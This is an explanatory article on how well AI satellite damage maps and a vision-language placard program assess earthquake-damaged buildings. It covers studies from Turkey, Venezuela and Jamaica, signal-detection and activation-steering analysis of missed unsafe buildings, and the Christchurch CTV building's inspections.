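A satellite camera records light from the surfaces that face it, which for a building is mostly the roof. If an earthquake cracks a block's columns but leaves the roof in place, the pixels inside the footprint hardly change. Robinson and colleagues say that HASTE does not count such damage. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that optical satellite images show collapsed buildings reliably but often don't show cracked façades, internal collapse and local deformation. The block in Carabobo with a crack in a ground-floor column would look undamaged from above.

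Even the collapse of a whole storey can be hard to see. Many blocks of flats have shops or parking on the ground floor, with few walls to stiffen it, which engineers call a soft storey. In an earthquake, its columns may fail and the floors above may drop about three metres, largely intact. The roof is then lower, but from directly overhead it has the same shape and almost the same position. *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, a public set of damage maps, warns that the damage in Caracas was largely of this kind or inside buildings, and offers its map of the city only as an aid to human review.

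A shorter shadow might reveal the drop. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a building that has lost three metres of height casts a shadow three metres shorter, which is six pixels in an image with half-metre pixels. But the sun is rarely at the same height in both images, and in a dense street the shadow falls on other buildings. Collecting more views works better. Drones can photograph façades from the side, and laser scanning can measure the height of the roof, which helps if the height before the earthquake is also known. But laser pulses do not pass through walls, and the measured points are usually too far apart to show fine cracks. Cioppa and colleagues add that batteries, weather and flight rules limit how much of a city drones can cover.

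### Rubble, cloud and misplaced outlines

HASTE calculates a building's damaged share from the pixels inside its footprint, but walls often fall outwards. If a façade has collapsed into the street and the roof still stands, the rubble lies outside the footprint and does not count. HASTE therefore also calculates the share with a margin of 10 or 20 metres around the footprint. This includes some of the rubble, but the larger area lowers the damaged share. For a house 10 metres square, a 10-metre margin increases the area from 100 square metres to about 814, so 60 square metres of rubble beside the house would raise its damaged share from zero to only 7 per cent. An intact house next door might get the same 7 per cent from the same rubble. Robinson and colleagues conclude that their maps seldom flag intact buildings and tend to miss damaged ones. A program that learned to link rubble to the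 wall it fell from could do better.

Cloud can hide whole districts. When Microsoft's lab mapped the Black River area of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, cloud covered 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints. HASTE marks such buildings as unknown, which is right as long as nobody using the map reads "unknown" as "undamaged". Radar works through cloud and at night, but its images are grainy and distorted. Guo and colleagues tested five models that compare an ordinary earlier image with a later radar image. The models detected only 8 to 12 per cent of damaged buildings that stood among intact ones.

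The angle of the camera also matters. Unless a satellite is directly overhead, a roof appears shifted sideways from the building's base by

shift = height of the roof × tan(angle from the vertical)

A roof 30 metres up appears shifted by 11 metres when the satellite is 20 degrees from the vertical. A footprint drawn at ground level may then cover part of the street, while some of the roof falls inside a neighbour's outline. xBD corrected for misalignment by moving each disaster's later images by a fixed distance. That method cannot correct tall and low buildings at once, because their roofs shift by different amounts.

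Footprints may also be years old. A block built after the map was drawn has no outline, so a program that works from footprints does not assess it. Volunteers maintain much of OpenStreetMap, a common source of footprints, and its coverage varies from place to place. Better alignment, newer maps and a second satellite pass can remove many of these errors, but all three may be unavailable on the first night after an earthquake.

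### When the program judges the street

Damage tends to cluster, because neighbouring buildings shake about equally hard and are often built similarly. A program can therefore score well by recognising a damaged street without examining each building in it. Guo and colleagues tested nine leading models for this on xBD, and each missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

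Such buildings might be harder to recognise, so the researchers also cut buildings out of their images and pasted them, unaltered, into other streets. They did this for disasters other than floods, with the seven models that allowed such a test. The models classified a damaged building as damaged in only 11 to 23 per cent of cases when it was moved among intact ones, but classified an intact building as damaged in 73 to 87 per cent of cases when it was moved among badly damaged ones. When the researchers removed the building and left an empty plot among damaged neighbours, the models still classified the plot as damaged more than half the time.

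This is a serious weakness for placards, because people have usually left a street of collapsed houses but may still be living in the one dangerous block of an otherwise sound street. Standard tests contain few such cases. In xBD, excluding floods, 10 per cent of damaged buildings have mostly intact neighbours, compared with 43 per cent in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

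Better training can fix part of the problem. Guo and colleagues added two models, one that receives only the building and a thin rim around it, and one trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. With these additions, the original models recognised 42 to 54 per cent of the transplanted damaged buildings. An earlier remedy, training on artificial images of single damaged buildings, taught a model to find 88 per cent of such artificial cases but did not improve its overall performance on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. Even a model that received almost nothing but the building missed about four in ten destroyed buildings that stood among intact ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that such buildings are rare in the training data and may look different from the wide fields of rubble where whole districts have collapsed.

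### Cracks and sides that nobody photographed

Under the Turkish rules, the line between moderate and heavy damage to a masonry wall can be a crack width of 10 millimetres. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, such a crack is a thirtieth of a pixel wide. Drones can take pictures with pixels a few centimetres wide, which is still wider than the crack. Only a close photograph can show whether the crack is wider than 10 millimetres, and someone has to take it in the right place.

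A photograph from the street usually shows one side of a building, so even a perfect reading of it will miss a failed column at the back. In *EIDSeg*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,266 pictures of earthquake damage, mostly from social media, and noted that such pictures often don't show whether a load-bearing wall has failed or what the building is made of. People also choose what to photograph, and may send a dramatic picture of a fallen chimney but none of the basement.

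More photographs would solve much of this problem. Residents could photograph every side and every accessible column, and a program could require all of these photographs before giving a result. But plaster, cladding and suspended ceilings would still cover parts of the structure, which is why an engineering evaluation may involve breaking them open.

### Why a new disaster lowers the score

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The camera, season, style of building or type of damage can differ. Published scores often don't reflect the effect of this shift. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) points out that the standard test images come from disasters that are also in the training data, so a good score shows only that a model can judge other streets in those disasters.

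xBD has little data on earthquake damage. The only event it lists as an earthquake is Mexico City in 2017. It lists the 2018 disaster in Palu, Indonesia, an earthquake followed by a tsunami, as a tsunami. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) describes the damage in the Mexican images as a handful of buildings among intact blocks. *Multiclass Post-Earthquake Building Assessment Integrating High-Resolution Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery* (Singh, Hoskere and Milillo, 2024) reports that only 3 of 51,500 buildings are labelled "destroyed". It gives this figure for the whole of xBD, but the figure can only refer to Mexico City, since the full collection has more than 31,000 destroyed buildings.

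Researchers usually measure the effect of domain shift with a score called macro-F1. For each damage grade, they first combine recall with precision, the share of buildings given that grade that really belong to it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 per cent of a city's buildings are undamaged and a program labels every building "no damage". Its accuracy is 90 per cent, but its F1 is 0.95 for "no damage" and zero for the other three grades, so its macro-F1 is only 0.24.

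Mouradi and Kshirsagar tested the xView2 winner's networks, which were trained on xBD, on satellite images of Louisiana after Hurricane Ida in 2021. Without further training on images from Ida, the networks scored a macro-F1 of 0.174. They still found the buildings, but their F1 was 0.004 for minor damage, 0.048 for major damage and zero for destroyed buildings. After training on labelled images from Ida, the same set-up scored a macro-F1 of 0.524, and the best variant, which used sharpened images, scored 0.555.

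The test was small, because the Ida collection has only 87 pairs of images and the researchers kept a tenth of them for the final test. Hurricanes also damage buildings differently than earthquakes do. The researchers quote an earlier test on the same collection, in which the F1 for destroyed buildings was only 0.04 without adaptation.

A score of 0.555 doesn't mean the program is right 55.5 per cent of the time, and it gives little information about false negatives. In the best variant, F1 for destroyed buildings was 0.516. A program could get about this score either by finding every destroyed building and raising two false alarms for each one, or by finding about a third of them and raising no false alarms. An authority that issues placards needs to know which kind of program it has, because the second would clear about two-thirds of the destroyed buildings.

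Accuracy falls in a similar way for earthquakes. Guo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.822 for the xView2 winner on xBD. In İslahiye, which was not in its training data, the score was 0.467, even though the program had to distinguish only three grades instead of four. It found 22 of the 72 destroyed buildings, and another model found one. Accuracy also falls with photographs taken from the ground. Türer and colleagues built a system partly from Turkish photographs. It gave the right damage grade for 74 per cent of pictures from the 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea, but a version with a more advanced final step was right for only 42 per cent of pictures from Mexico City. In Pohang, F1 was 0.84 for "zero" and 0.64 for "heavy", but 0.38 for "slight" and 0.13 for "medium", the grades that include many of the buildings families might hope to move back into.

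Adapting a model to a new disaster usually requires labels from that disaster, which are scarce in the first days. HASTE therefore has the analyst label part of the new scene. Other researchers try to adapt models without new labels. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) presents a method that generally outperformed earlier ones on a worldwide test. According to the paper, the task is hard because both the share of damaged buildings and the appearance of the damage change from one disaster to the next, which limits even large models trained on many satellite images.

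### Labels made from the same images

The reference labels used to test a program often come from images, not from inspectors. The annotators of xBD graded each building from a satellite image taken after the disaster. Experts then checked a random sample, found that 2 to 3 per cent of the labels were wrong and corrected them. This shows that the experts mostly agreed with the annotators about the images, but nobody went to the buildings to look for cracked columns. Gupta and colleagues, who created xBD, say that their scale cannot match the precision of one meant for on-site inspection.

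Suppose an earthquake leaves 100 dangerous buildings, 60 of which show damage from above. The annotators label these 60 as damaged and the other 40 as intact. A program that finds 57 of the 60 will have a reported sensitivity of 95 per cent, although it has found only 57 per cent of the dangerous buildings. If it flagged one of the other 40, that would count as a mistake. More training on such labels would therefore make the program more likely to classify buildings with hidden damage as intact.

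The same problem affects the 90 per cent that Tehrani and colleagues measured, since their answers came from xBD. It also affects most of HASTE's accuracy reports, for which analysts label a sample of buildings from the imagery. Volunteers who checked the Venezuelan map of La Guaira also worked from images. They could catch a program mistaking a blue tarpaulin for a hole in a roof, but could not show that a building with an intact roof was safe.

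Labels for ground photographs have limits too. Huang and colleagues used six annotators with no engineering background, whose markings overlapped by a little over 70 per cent by the end of the work. The annotators were told to treat a building as undamaged if its cracks were too small to show in the picture. A program that reproduced their labels perfectly would follow the same rule, which nobody should use to choose a placard.

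Only visits to the buildings can avoid this circularity. Singh and colleagues used the damage classes that the Turkish environment ministry had recorded after the 2023 earthquakes, and matched each record to a building footprint by its coordinates. Labels from inspections can include damage that no satellite could show, but they also include the inspectors' mistakes.

### Weaknesses that leave no mark

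Singh and colleagues tested whether other data could make up for what satellite images lack. They gave their model estimates of ground shaking at each building, radar measurements of surface changes, and a measure of soil stiffness. On 14,369 test buildings, accuracy rose from 70 to 77 per cent and macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.49. The extra data helped more when the team trained the model in one region and tested it in three others, where average macro-F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.43. The same earthquakes had hit all four regions, so the study does not show whether the gain would carry over to another disaster.

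The shaking data helped most, and the soil data added little, perhaps because the soil map was too coarse to distinguish neighboring buildings. Shaking estimates have a similar limit, since two buildings on the same street get almost the same value even if one has weaker columns. *Multi-class Seismic Building Damage Assessment from InSAR Imagery* (2025) combines radar with fragility curves, which give the probability of damage to a type of building at each level of shaking. Residents need to know about their own building, but these curves describe an average building of its type.

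Sensors inside a building can provide evidence about its condition, because damage changes the way it vibrates, but most blocks of flats have no such sensors when an earthquake comes. *Bayesian-Optimized Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Post-Earthquake Damage Assessment* (2026) notes that a model trained on one structure often does badly on another, since each building is "effectively unique". It proposes a way to transfer what a model has learned from several buildings to a new one and to estimate the damage storey by storey.

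Some dangers have no visible sign. The concrete may be weaker than the drawings specify, the steel ties inside a column may be too far apart, or the ground under the foundations may have loosened without yet moving. Drawings, concrete samples and soil tests can reveal these problems, but a photograph of the surface cannot, however sharp it is. Suppose two buildings look identical in photographs, but one has half the steel it needs. A program that uses only the photographs will give both the same verdict, so it will either clear the dangerous building or condemn the sound one.

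## How often have these systems been wrong about real buildings?

To find out how many dangerous buildings a damage map misses, someone has to visit buildings the map shows as intact. Few people have time for that after an earthquake. The published checks are therefore small, and some use satellite images instead of visits.

### Hospitals, dialysis centres and pharmacies in Turkey

After the February 2023 earthquakes, Microsoft and Google each used AI to map damaged buildings in southern Turkey from satellite images. In *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) tested whether the maps could show which health facilities were damaged, which engineers on the ground often need weeks or months to establish. They located 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun,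 and looked up each one on both maps.

Microsoft's map gives the damaged share of each building's footprint, and the researchers counted a building as damaged if that share was above 40 per cent. Google's map uses the estimated probability that a building has major damage or is destroyed. For each city, its developers chose the threshold at which precision equals recall, so the number of false alarms equals the number of damaged buildings missed. This threshold suits counting damaged buildings, but an authority that issued placards would probably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

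The researchers had reports from the ground only for the dialysis centres, from the Turkish Nephrological Institute. For the hospitals, two people judged the damage from satellite images. Nobody had reliable data on the pharmacies, so the accuracy figures cover just 38 facilities, seven of them damaged. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Microsoft map | Google map |
|---|---|---|
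| **Damaged hospitals found** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Damaged dialysis centres found** | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Sensitivity** | 43% (3 of 7) | 43% (3 of 7) |
| **Specificity** | 94% (29 of 31) | 97% (30 of 31) |

The study included only seven damaged facilities, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 10 to 82 per cent. The result is consistent with either a very poor map or a fairly good one, although a sensitivity of 90 per cent or more is unlikely.

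Ramachandran and colleagues think the maps did better on hospitals because hospitals are large and stand apart from other buildings. The method of checking may also have raised the maps' scores. The people who assessed the hospitals for comparison also used satellite images, so they would have counted a hospital with cracked columns under an intact roof as undamaged. For the damaged dialysis centres, where the comparison used information from the ground, seven of the two maps' eight classifications were wrong.

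The team then examined images of 50 facilities to see what had gone wrong. In 13 cases, Microsoft's footprints had merged several small buildings into one. If three buildings of equal size are merged and one collapses, only 33 per cent of the combined footprint is damaged. This is below the 40 per cent threshold, so the map shows all three as undamaged. Google's map marks buildings with points instead of outlines. In eight cases it had several points on one large building, so damage to a single wing could count as damage to a whole hospital.

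In 11 cases, at least one map misjudged the damage itself, and six of these buildings looked completely destroyed. This is surprising because rubble should be the easiest damage to see from above. The source or date of the images may explain some of these misses, and the researchers recommend training the programs specifically on flattened buildings.

Pooling the results by area identified more of the damaged facilities. The researchers divided the cities into cells of an eighth of a square kilometre, calculated the share of damaged buildings in each cell, and treated every facility in the worst quarter of cells as probably damaged. With Microsoft's map, this method identified five of the seven damaged facilities (71 per cent), but false alarms rose from two to four. With Google's map, it identified four, and false alarms rose from one to five.

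The results improved because a damaged building that the map had missed, such as a dialysis centre, now counted as damaged when buildings around it were. That is good enough for deciding where to set up a temporary clinic or send inspectors first, but not for choosing a building's placard, because every building in a cell would get the same rating. A cell on Microsoft's map contained 36 buildings on average.

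The researchers could not say which map was right about the pharmacies, but they could measure how far the maps agreed. Microsoft's marked 51 of the 492 facilities as damaged and Google's marked 21. Two maps that mark so few buildings will agree about most of them by chance, and a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

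Kappa is 1 if the maps agree completely and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here chance agreement is (51 ÷ 492 × 21 ÷ 492) + (441 ÷ 492 × 471 ÷ 492), or 86.3 per cent. The reported kappa of 0.32 implies that the maps agreed on 446 of the 492 facilities, or 90.7 per cent. Neither map marked 433 of these, and both marked the other 13. The remaining 46 facilities were marked on only one map. Agreement was slightly better after pooling, with a kappa of 0.38. In İskenderun, kappa for individual facilities was 0.05, which is close to chance.

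### Why agreement between maps is weak evidence

Britain's Earthquake Engineering Field Investigation Team used satellite damage maps to decide where to send its engineers in Turkey. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these maps with one another, with the environment ministry's inspections and with the team's own survey of 330 structures. It found that the maps differed, especially on buildings that were damaged but still standing.

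Some pairs matched fairly well. Microsoft's map had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match, with the map from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite service, where people grade the damage by eye. But its correlation with the ministry's inspections was only 0.29. The Microsoft and Copernicus maps both rely on sharp photographs from above, so they can agree about a building and both be wrong. In Antakya, Microsoft's map gave a damaged share of 0 per cent to a building that the British engineers graded 4 out of 5, "very heavy damage", because of what they saw on its sides.

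A radar map from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology correlated weakly with the assessments by both Copernicus (0.31) and the ministry (0.28). Its pixels were 30 metres wide, wider than many buildings, and Voelker and colleagues consider such maps suitable only for finding larger areas of collapse.

People reading satellite images without a classifier also missed many collapsed buildings. When the researchers sorted buildings into collapsed and standing, the Copernicus map matched the ministry's records for 96.1 per cent of them. That figure was high because most buildings had not collapsed, and the map missed 50.3 per cent of those the ministry had recorded as collapsed. Some of these misses may be faults in the comparison, since the ministry's data came from an early stage of its survey, the two sources may define collapse differently, and a record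 can be matched to the wrong building.

The same study shows how much a program's score depends on whose labels it is tested against. One program used detailed radar images to classify buildings as collapsed or standing. It missed 3.7 per cent of the buildings that Copernicus had labelled as collapsed, but 23.0 per cent of those that the ministry had. Its developers had trained it partly on Copernicus labels, so the first test mostly measured how well it had learned to imitate them.

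That program also found most collapsed buildings, missing 23 per cent of them, but its overall accuracy against the ministry's records was 58.7 per cent. It must therefore have marked more than 40 per cent of the standing buildings as collapsed.

Damage maps can agree about whole cities and still differ about individual buildings. *Evaluating Urban Building Damage of 2023 Kahramanmaras, Turkey Earthquake Sequence*, another radar study, ranked four Turkish cities by damage in much the same order as Microsoft had. In the four neighbourhoods where it compared buildings one by one, it detected 65 of the 97 that Microsoft had marked as damaged, and in İslahiye only 6 of 13. An official could have used either map to decide which city needed the most inspectors, but a family in one of the other 32 buildings would have got different answers about whether their building was damaged.

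Measuring height may be a more promising way to detect collapsed storeys. *Post-Earthquake Damage Mapping via Remote Sensing* (Taşkın, Musaoğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares building heights using pairs of satellite images taken from different angles. It covered 48,092 buildings around Kahramanmaraş within an hour and estimated how many floors each had lost. In a check of 361 buildings against street-level photographs, it was right about the floors 93 per cent of the time. Such a map would show a block that had lost its ground floor, even if the roof were intact, but would miss one with cracked columns that had not yet given way.

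### How many buildings were damaged in Venezuela?

Within a week of the earthquakes of June 2026, published estimates of damaged buildings in Venezuela ranged from 855 to 58,870. Both figures appear in RSOE EDIS's *Over 58,000 buildings likely damaged or destroyed in Venezuela* (2026), a disaster information service's copy of a news report. The president of the National Assembly had announced the lower figure, which included 189 total collapses. The researchers Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek estimated the higher figure from satellite radar taken the day after the earthquakes. They called it preliminary and unverified on the ground, and said it reflected "abrupt surface change consistent with damage". The World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026) states that the official count was still only 856 in mid-July, while other early assessments were in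 the thousands.

Other groups mapped particular places. Microsoft's lab used HASTE on the coast of La Guaira state, north of Caracas, where it flagged 8,400 of about 72,000 buildings, or 12 per cent of those not hidden by cloud. The public collection *2026 Venezuela earthquake* contains results from the radar researchers and from fAIr, a Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team program that mapped Caracas and five smaller places. EU Space's *Two earthquakes leave severe damage across northern Venezuela* (2026) reports what Copernicus found in part of Caraballeda, a town on the La Guaira coast.

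| Source | Area | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official count** | Venezuela | Buildings reported as damaged | 855 |
| **Radar** | Affected region | Buildings with abrupt surface change | 58,870 |
| **HASTE** | La Guaira coast | Damage visible from above | 8,400 of about 72,000 |
| **fAIr** | Three towns on that coast | Minor damage or worse, seen from above | 6,741 of 48,291 |
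| **fAIr** | Caracas | Minor damage or worse, seen from above | 13,827 of 157,252 |
| **Radar** | Caracas | Buildings with signs of damage | None |
| **Copernicus** | Part of Caraballeda | Affected structures | 890 |

These totals can't be added together or used to correct one another, because they cover different but overlapping areas and use different thresholds for damage. fAIr marked 13,827 buildings in Caracas and graded 12,074 of them as having only minor damage. An analyst who counted only major damage and destruction would report 1,753.

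The two programs also use different lists of buildings. fAIr detects footprints on an earlier image, while HASTE takes them from an existing public map. On the coast they marked similar shares of buildings, 14 and 12 per cent, but the Turkish comparisons show that similar totals can hide many differences about individual buildings. In Caraballeda, fAIr marked 434 buildings in its whole area, about half the number that Copernicus found in part of the area it covered. The boundaries may not match, and Copernicus counts affected "structures", so the gap doesn't show which count was more accurate.

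The radar result for Caracas was clearly wrong as a count of damaged buildings. The World Bank cites a UNICEF figure of 432 damaged schools in the Capital District, 34 per cent of the schools there. This kind of radar has coarse pixels, and much of the damage in Caracas was inside buildings or in a lower storey. An official who relied on the map to assign inspectors might have sent them all to the coast.

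fAIr's figure may still be wrong. Some of its 12,074 cases of minor damage may be old roofs or shadows, and it may have missed other buildings altogether. Robinson and colleagues, who developed HASTE, give no accuracy figure for Venezuela either, but they recorded which buildings looked damaged in one satellite image and intact in another.

By 7 September, inspectors had carried out 63,179 inspections, according to Diario Primicia's *Aumenta a 63.179 la cifra de infraestructuras inspeccionadas* (2026). They classed 36,698 buildings as green, 14,900 as yellow and 11,561 as red. (These add up to 20 fewer than the total.) The early official count of 855 was therefore far below the number of buildings that people could not safely occupy.

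However, the inspections don't settle how accurate the maps were. The number of inspections happens to be close to the radar estimate of 58,870, but 58 per cent of the inspected buildings were green. Diario Primicia reports 30,089 inspections in the capital but gives the colours only for the whole country, so its figures don't show how many red buildings are in Caracas.

CiudadCCS's *Evalúan cerca de 7 mil edificaciones tras doblete sísmico en La Guaira* (2026) reports that inspectors in La Guaira had evaluated about 7,000 buildings by 21 July and found at least 3,237 habitable. That is fewer than half, whereas HASTE had flagged 12 per cent of the state's coastal buildings. Inspectors may have gone to the worst places first, HASTE may have missed many damaged buildings, or both. Finding out would require matching each placard to a building footprint and comparing the inspectors' verdict with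 HASTE's, including for buildings that the maps left unmarked.

### A program that proposes placards

Programs that work from photographs taken on the ground can attempt the inspector's decision itself. One of these, SeisMLLM, uses a vision-language model to propose a green, yellow or red placard under the ATC-20 rules. The accompanying dataset, SeisMLLM-1K, contains 3,421 photographs of 1,306 buildings from 17 earthquakes, with a placard colour for each building.

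In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) rebuilt SeisMLLM around a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested it on the collection's 65 test buildings. The program first has the model describe the damage on a form, using all the photographs of a building, and rate hazards such as collapse, leaning and falling parapets. The program then looks up the relevant ATC-20 rules and three similar buildings, and the model chooses the placard it rates most probable.

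Of the 65 buildings, 37 should have been red, 11 yellow and 17 green. The program gave 10 buildings a red placard, all correctly, but missed the other 27 unsafe buildings. Its sensitivity was therefore 10 out of 37, or 27 per cent. Zhou's figures imply that it gave 11 of the missed buildings a yellow placard and 16 a green one.

Zhou's reconstruction of SeisMLLM had an overall accuracy of 40 per cent, whereas a program that posted red every time would have scored 57 per cent. The original SeisMLLM had a reported accuracy of 66 per cent. Its developers had given it extra training in describing damage, which Zhou did not do, so the reconstruction's sensitivity of 27 per cent is weak evidence about the original.

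A program can miss unsafe buildings because it can't distinguish them from others, or because it requires too much evidence before it posts red. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make such judgements, separates these causes. A simple model based on the theory assumes that the program gives every building a score for how dangerous it looks. The scores of unsafe buildings form one bell curve, and the scores of all other buildings form another of the same width, centred lower on the scale. The program posts red when a score is above its decision threshold.

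The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime). A program that can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of zero. The distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold is called c. If c is zero, the threshold is exactly halfway, and a positive c means that the program demands more evidence than that before it posts red. Both can be calculated from H, the share of unsafe buildings that get a red placard, and F, the share of other buildings that get one:

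- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Since F was zero in this test and z(0) is infinite, Zhou used a standard correction that adds a half to each count and one to each total:

- H = 10.5 ÷ 38 = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.59
- F = 0.5 ÷ 29 = 0.017, so z(F) = −2.11
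- d′ = −0.59 + 2.11 = 1.52
- c = −½ × (−0.59 − 2.11) = 1.35

A d′ of 1.52 means the program could distinguish unsafe buildings from others moderately well. But its threshold was above the centre of the unsafe buildings' curve, so the program missed most of them. If the model of two bell curves is right, a threshold midway between the centres of the two curves would have caught 78 per cent of unsafe buildings and wrongly closed 22 per cent of the others, without the program getting any better at recognising damage.

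Zhou also directly lowered the probability threshold for posting a building red, until the program had posted 38 reds. The published figures imply that these included 25 of the 37 unsafe buildings and 13 of the 28 others. Changing the threshold alone therefore recovered 15 of the 27 unsafe buildings the program had missed, which suggests that the threshold was the main fault.

The program raised more false alarms than the theory predicts. With a d′ of 1.52, 38 red placards should have gone to about 30 unsafe buildings and 8 others. At the lower threshold, d′ was only 0.53. The program was apparently good at recognising a few obvious cases and much worse at judging the rest.

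Another of Zhou's tests also points to poor perception. When the program received the collection's own damage descriptions instead of writing them itself, its sensitivity rose from 27 to 62 per cent. It caught 13 buildings it had previously missed, and the figures imply that it still raised no false reds. Zhou's conclusion that the problem was "not a perception failure" therefore goes too far. The threshold explains more of the misses, but correcting it causes more false alarms.

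The second stage also had faults. Even when given the correct descriptions, the model matched the collection's colours for 69 per cent of the test buildings. A fixed rule that Zhou wrote for comparison matched them for 81.5 per cent. The rule posts red if there is severe collapse, leaning or other structural damage, and yellow if one of these is moderate or a lesser hazard is severe.

### Making the program more fearful

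The most unusual part of the study was an attempt to move the threshold from inside the model. Frightened people tend to judge risks as greater, and Zhou wondered whether he could produce a similar effect in a program. He showed the model photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, leaving out any of earthquakes, rubble or damaged buildings, and recorded the numbers in three of its internal layers. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gave a direction associated with fear, and he added half of that difference to the same layers while the model assessed buildings. This technique, called activation steering, requires no retraining.

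Adding the direction raised sensitivity from 27 to 75.7 per cent, meaning the program correctly identified 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings. When the same direction was subtracted, the program gave no building a red tag. A random change of the same size made little difference, as did a direction associated with happiness, so the result was not simply an effect of disturbing the model.

Steering also produced 10 false reds among the 28 other buildings, where there had been none. By Zhou's calculation, c fell from 1.35 to −0.16, close to the midpoint, meaning the program posted red more readily. d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so by this measure the program was slightly worse at identifying which buildings should be posted red. Steering still did better than simply changing the threshold, which produced the same number of reds but caught three fewer unsafe buildings.

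The proportion of red placards that are wrong depends on how many buildings are unsafe. In the test, 57 per cent were unsafe, and 28 of the 38 reds were right. Suppose the steered program judged 1,000 buildings of which 70 were unsafe, roughly the share of red placards after the Northridge earthquake. At the same error rates, it would correctly post about 53 reds, miss 17 unsafe buildings and wrongly close 332 others, so only about one red in seven would be right. The program might do better in a real city, where many buildings are plainly undamaged and would be easier to judge than those in the collection.

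Lowering the threshold further would not solve the problem, because with a d′ of 1.52, a program that caught 99 per cent of unsafe buildings would also post red placards on 79 per cent of the others. Only a higher d′, from better photographs or better recognition of damage, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

The test was also very small. By the rule of three, finding no false reds among 28 buildings is compatible with a true rate as high as about 10 per cent. Ten false reds are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 20 to 55 per cent. The rise in sensitivity was large enough to be convincing, but its confidence interval runs from 31 to 67 percentage points. Some of the test and training buildings came from the same earthquakes, which may have made the task easier than it would be after a new earthquake.

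Reluctance to report danger may be common in such models. Zhou cites a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus found 29 per cent of the hazards on construction sites and OpenAI's o3 found 33 per cent. Both models are old as of late 2026, and their successors are far more capable. An authority that wanted to use a current model would have to measure its d′ and c on earthquake damage, because a more capable model could recognise damage much better and still have the wrong threshold for reporting it.

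### Damaged, collapsed or unsafe to occupy

Missed damage was the more common error in most of these earthquake checks, but such programs don't always err that way. Analysts used images to judge a sample of buildings in the visible part of Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. HASTE found 96 per cent of the damaged buildings in that sample, and 82 per cent of its warnings were right. Robinson and colleagues report that an earlier version of the workflow found 80 per cent of the buildings that field surveys recorded as damaged after a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. Wind tears off roofs, and that damage is far easier to see in satellite images than cracked columns.

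The checks also provide little evidence about whether buildings were safe to occupy. The Turkish studies examined whether buildings were damaged or had collapsed, and nobody compared the maps with decisions about who could go home. The difference matters in Venezuela, where officials expected fewer than 10 per cent of the homes in the red category to need demolition, according to CiudadCCS's *Inspeccionan más de 47 mil inmuebles tras contingencia por los sismos*, so most are probably still standing and can be repaired. fAIr graded 821 buildings as destroyed in the six places it mapped. Even if all those grades were correct, they would not help a family decide whether to go back into a building that is still standing.

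SeisMLLM-1K uses placard colours, but more than half of its buildings are labelled red, and people chose which earthquakes and buildings to include. A better test would take a random sample of buildings after an earthquake, record the program's rating of each, and then send inspectors who had not seen the ratings. The sample would need roughly 140 dangerous buildings to measure a sensitivity of about 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points. At Northridge's rate of red placards, that would take about 2,000 inspections, far fewer than the 63,179 in Venezuela. The test would treat the inspectors' placards as correct, so any mistakes they made would make the result less reliable.

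## How reliable are the inspectors who would confirm?

Engineers would judge a program against inspectors' placards, and an authority would rely on an inspector's signature to catch the program's mistakes. Both uses assume that inspectors are usually right. A public inquiry in New Zealand examined that assumption in unusual detail for the Canterbury Television (CTV) building in Christchurch, which people inspected several times without AI before it collapsed.

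### The Canterbury Television building

The CTV building was a six-storey concrete block from the mid-1980s. It housed a television station, a language school, a counselling service and, from January 2011, a medical clinic. On 4 September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck about 40 kilometres west of the city. According to the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *From the September earthquake to the February earthquake*, part of its final report, the shaking in the city centre was about as strong as engineers expect once in 500 years on such ground. That is close to what the designer of a new building there had to allow for.

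The next afternoon, a team of four, including a chartered engineer, looked at the building's east and south sides from outside. The council officer who filled in the form had no training in post-earthquake assessment beyond that day's briefing. The team estimated the damage as "None" and posted a green placard, which advised the owner to get a detailed structural assessment.

Two days later, the council received an urgent request to inspect the building and sent three building officers. New Zealand's guidelines called for an engineer at any inspection of the inside, but no engineer was free. Neither the officers nor the manager who sent them knew about the first visit. The officers soon realised that the building was too complex for them, but decided to look around anyway and do their "bit for the war effort", as one of them put it. They checked part of the inside, including four or five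 columns in the car park, and saw no structural damage. They urged a man they took for the building manager to get an engineer, then confirmed the green placard.

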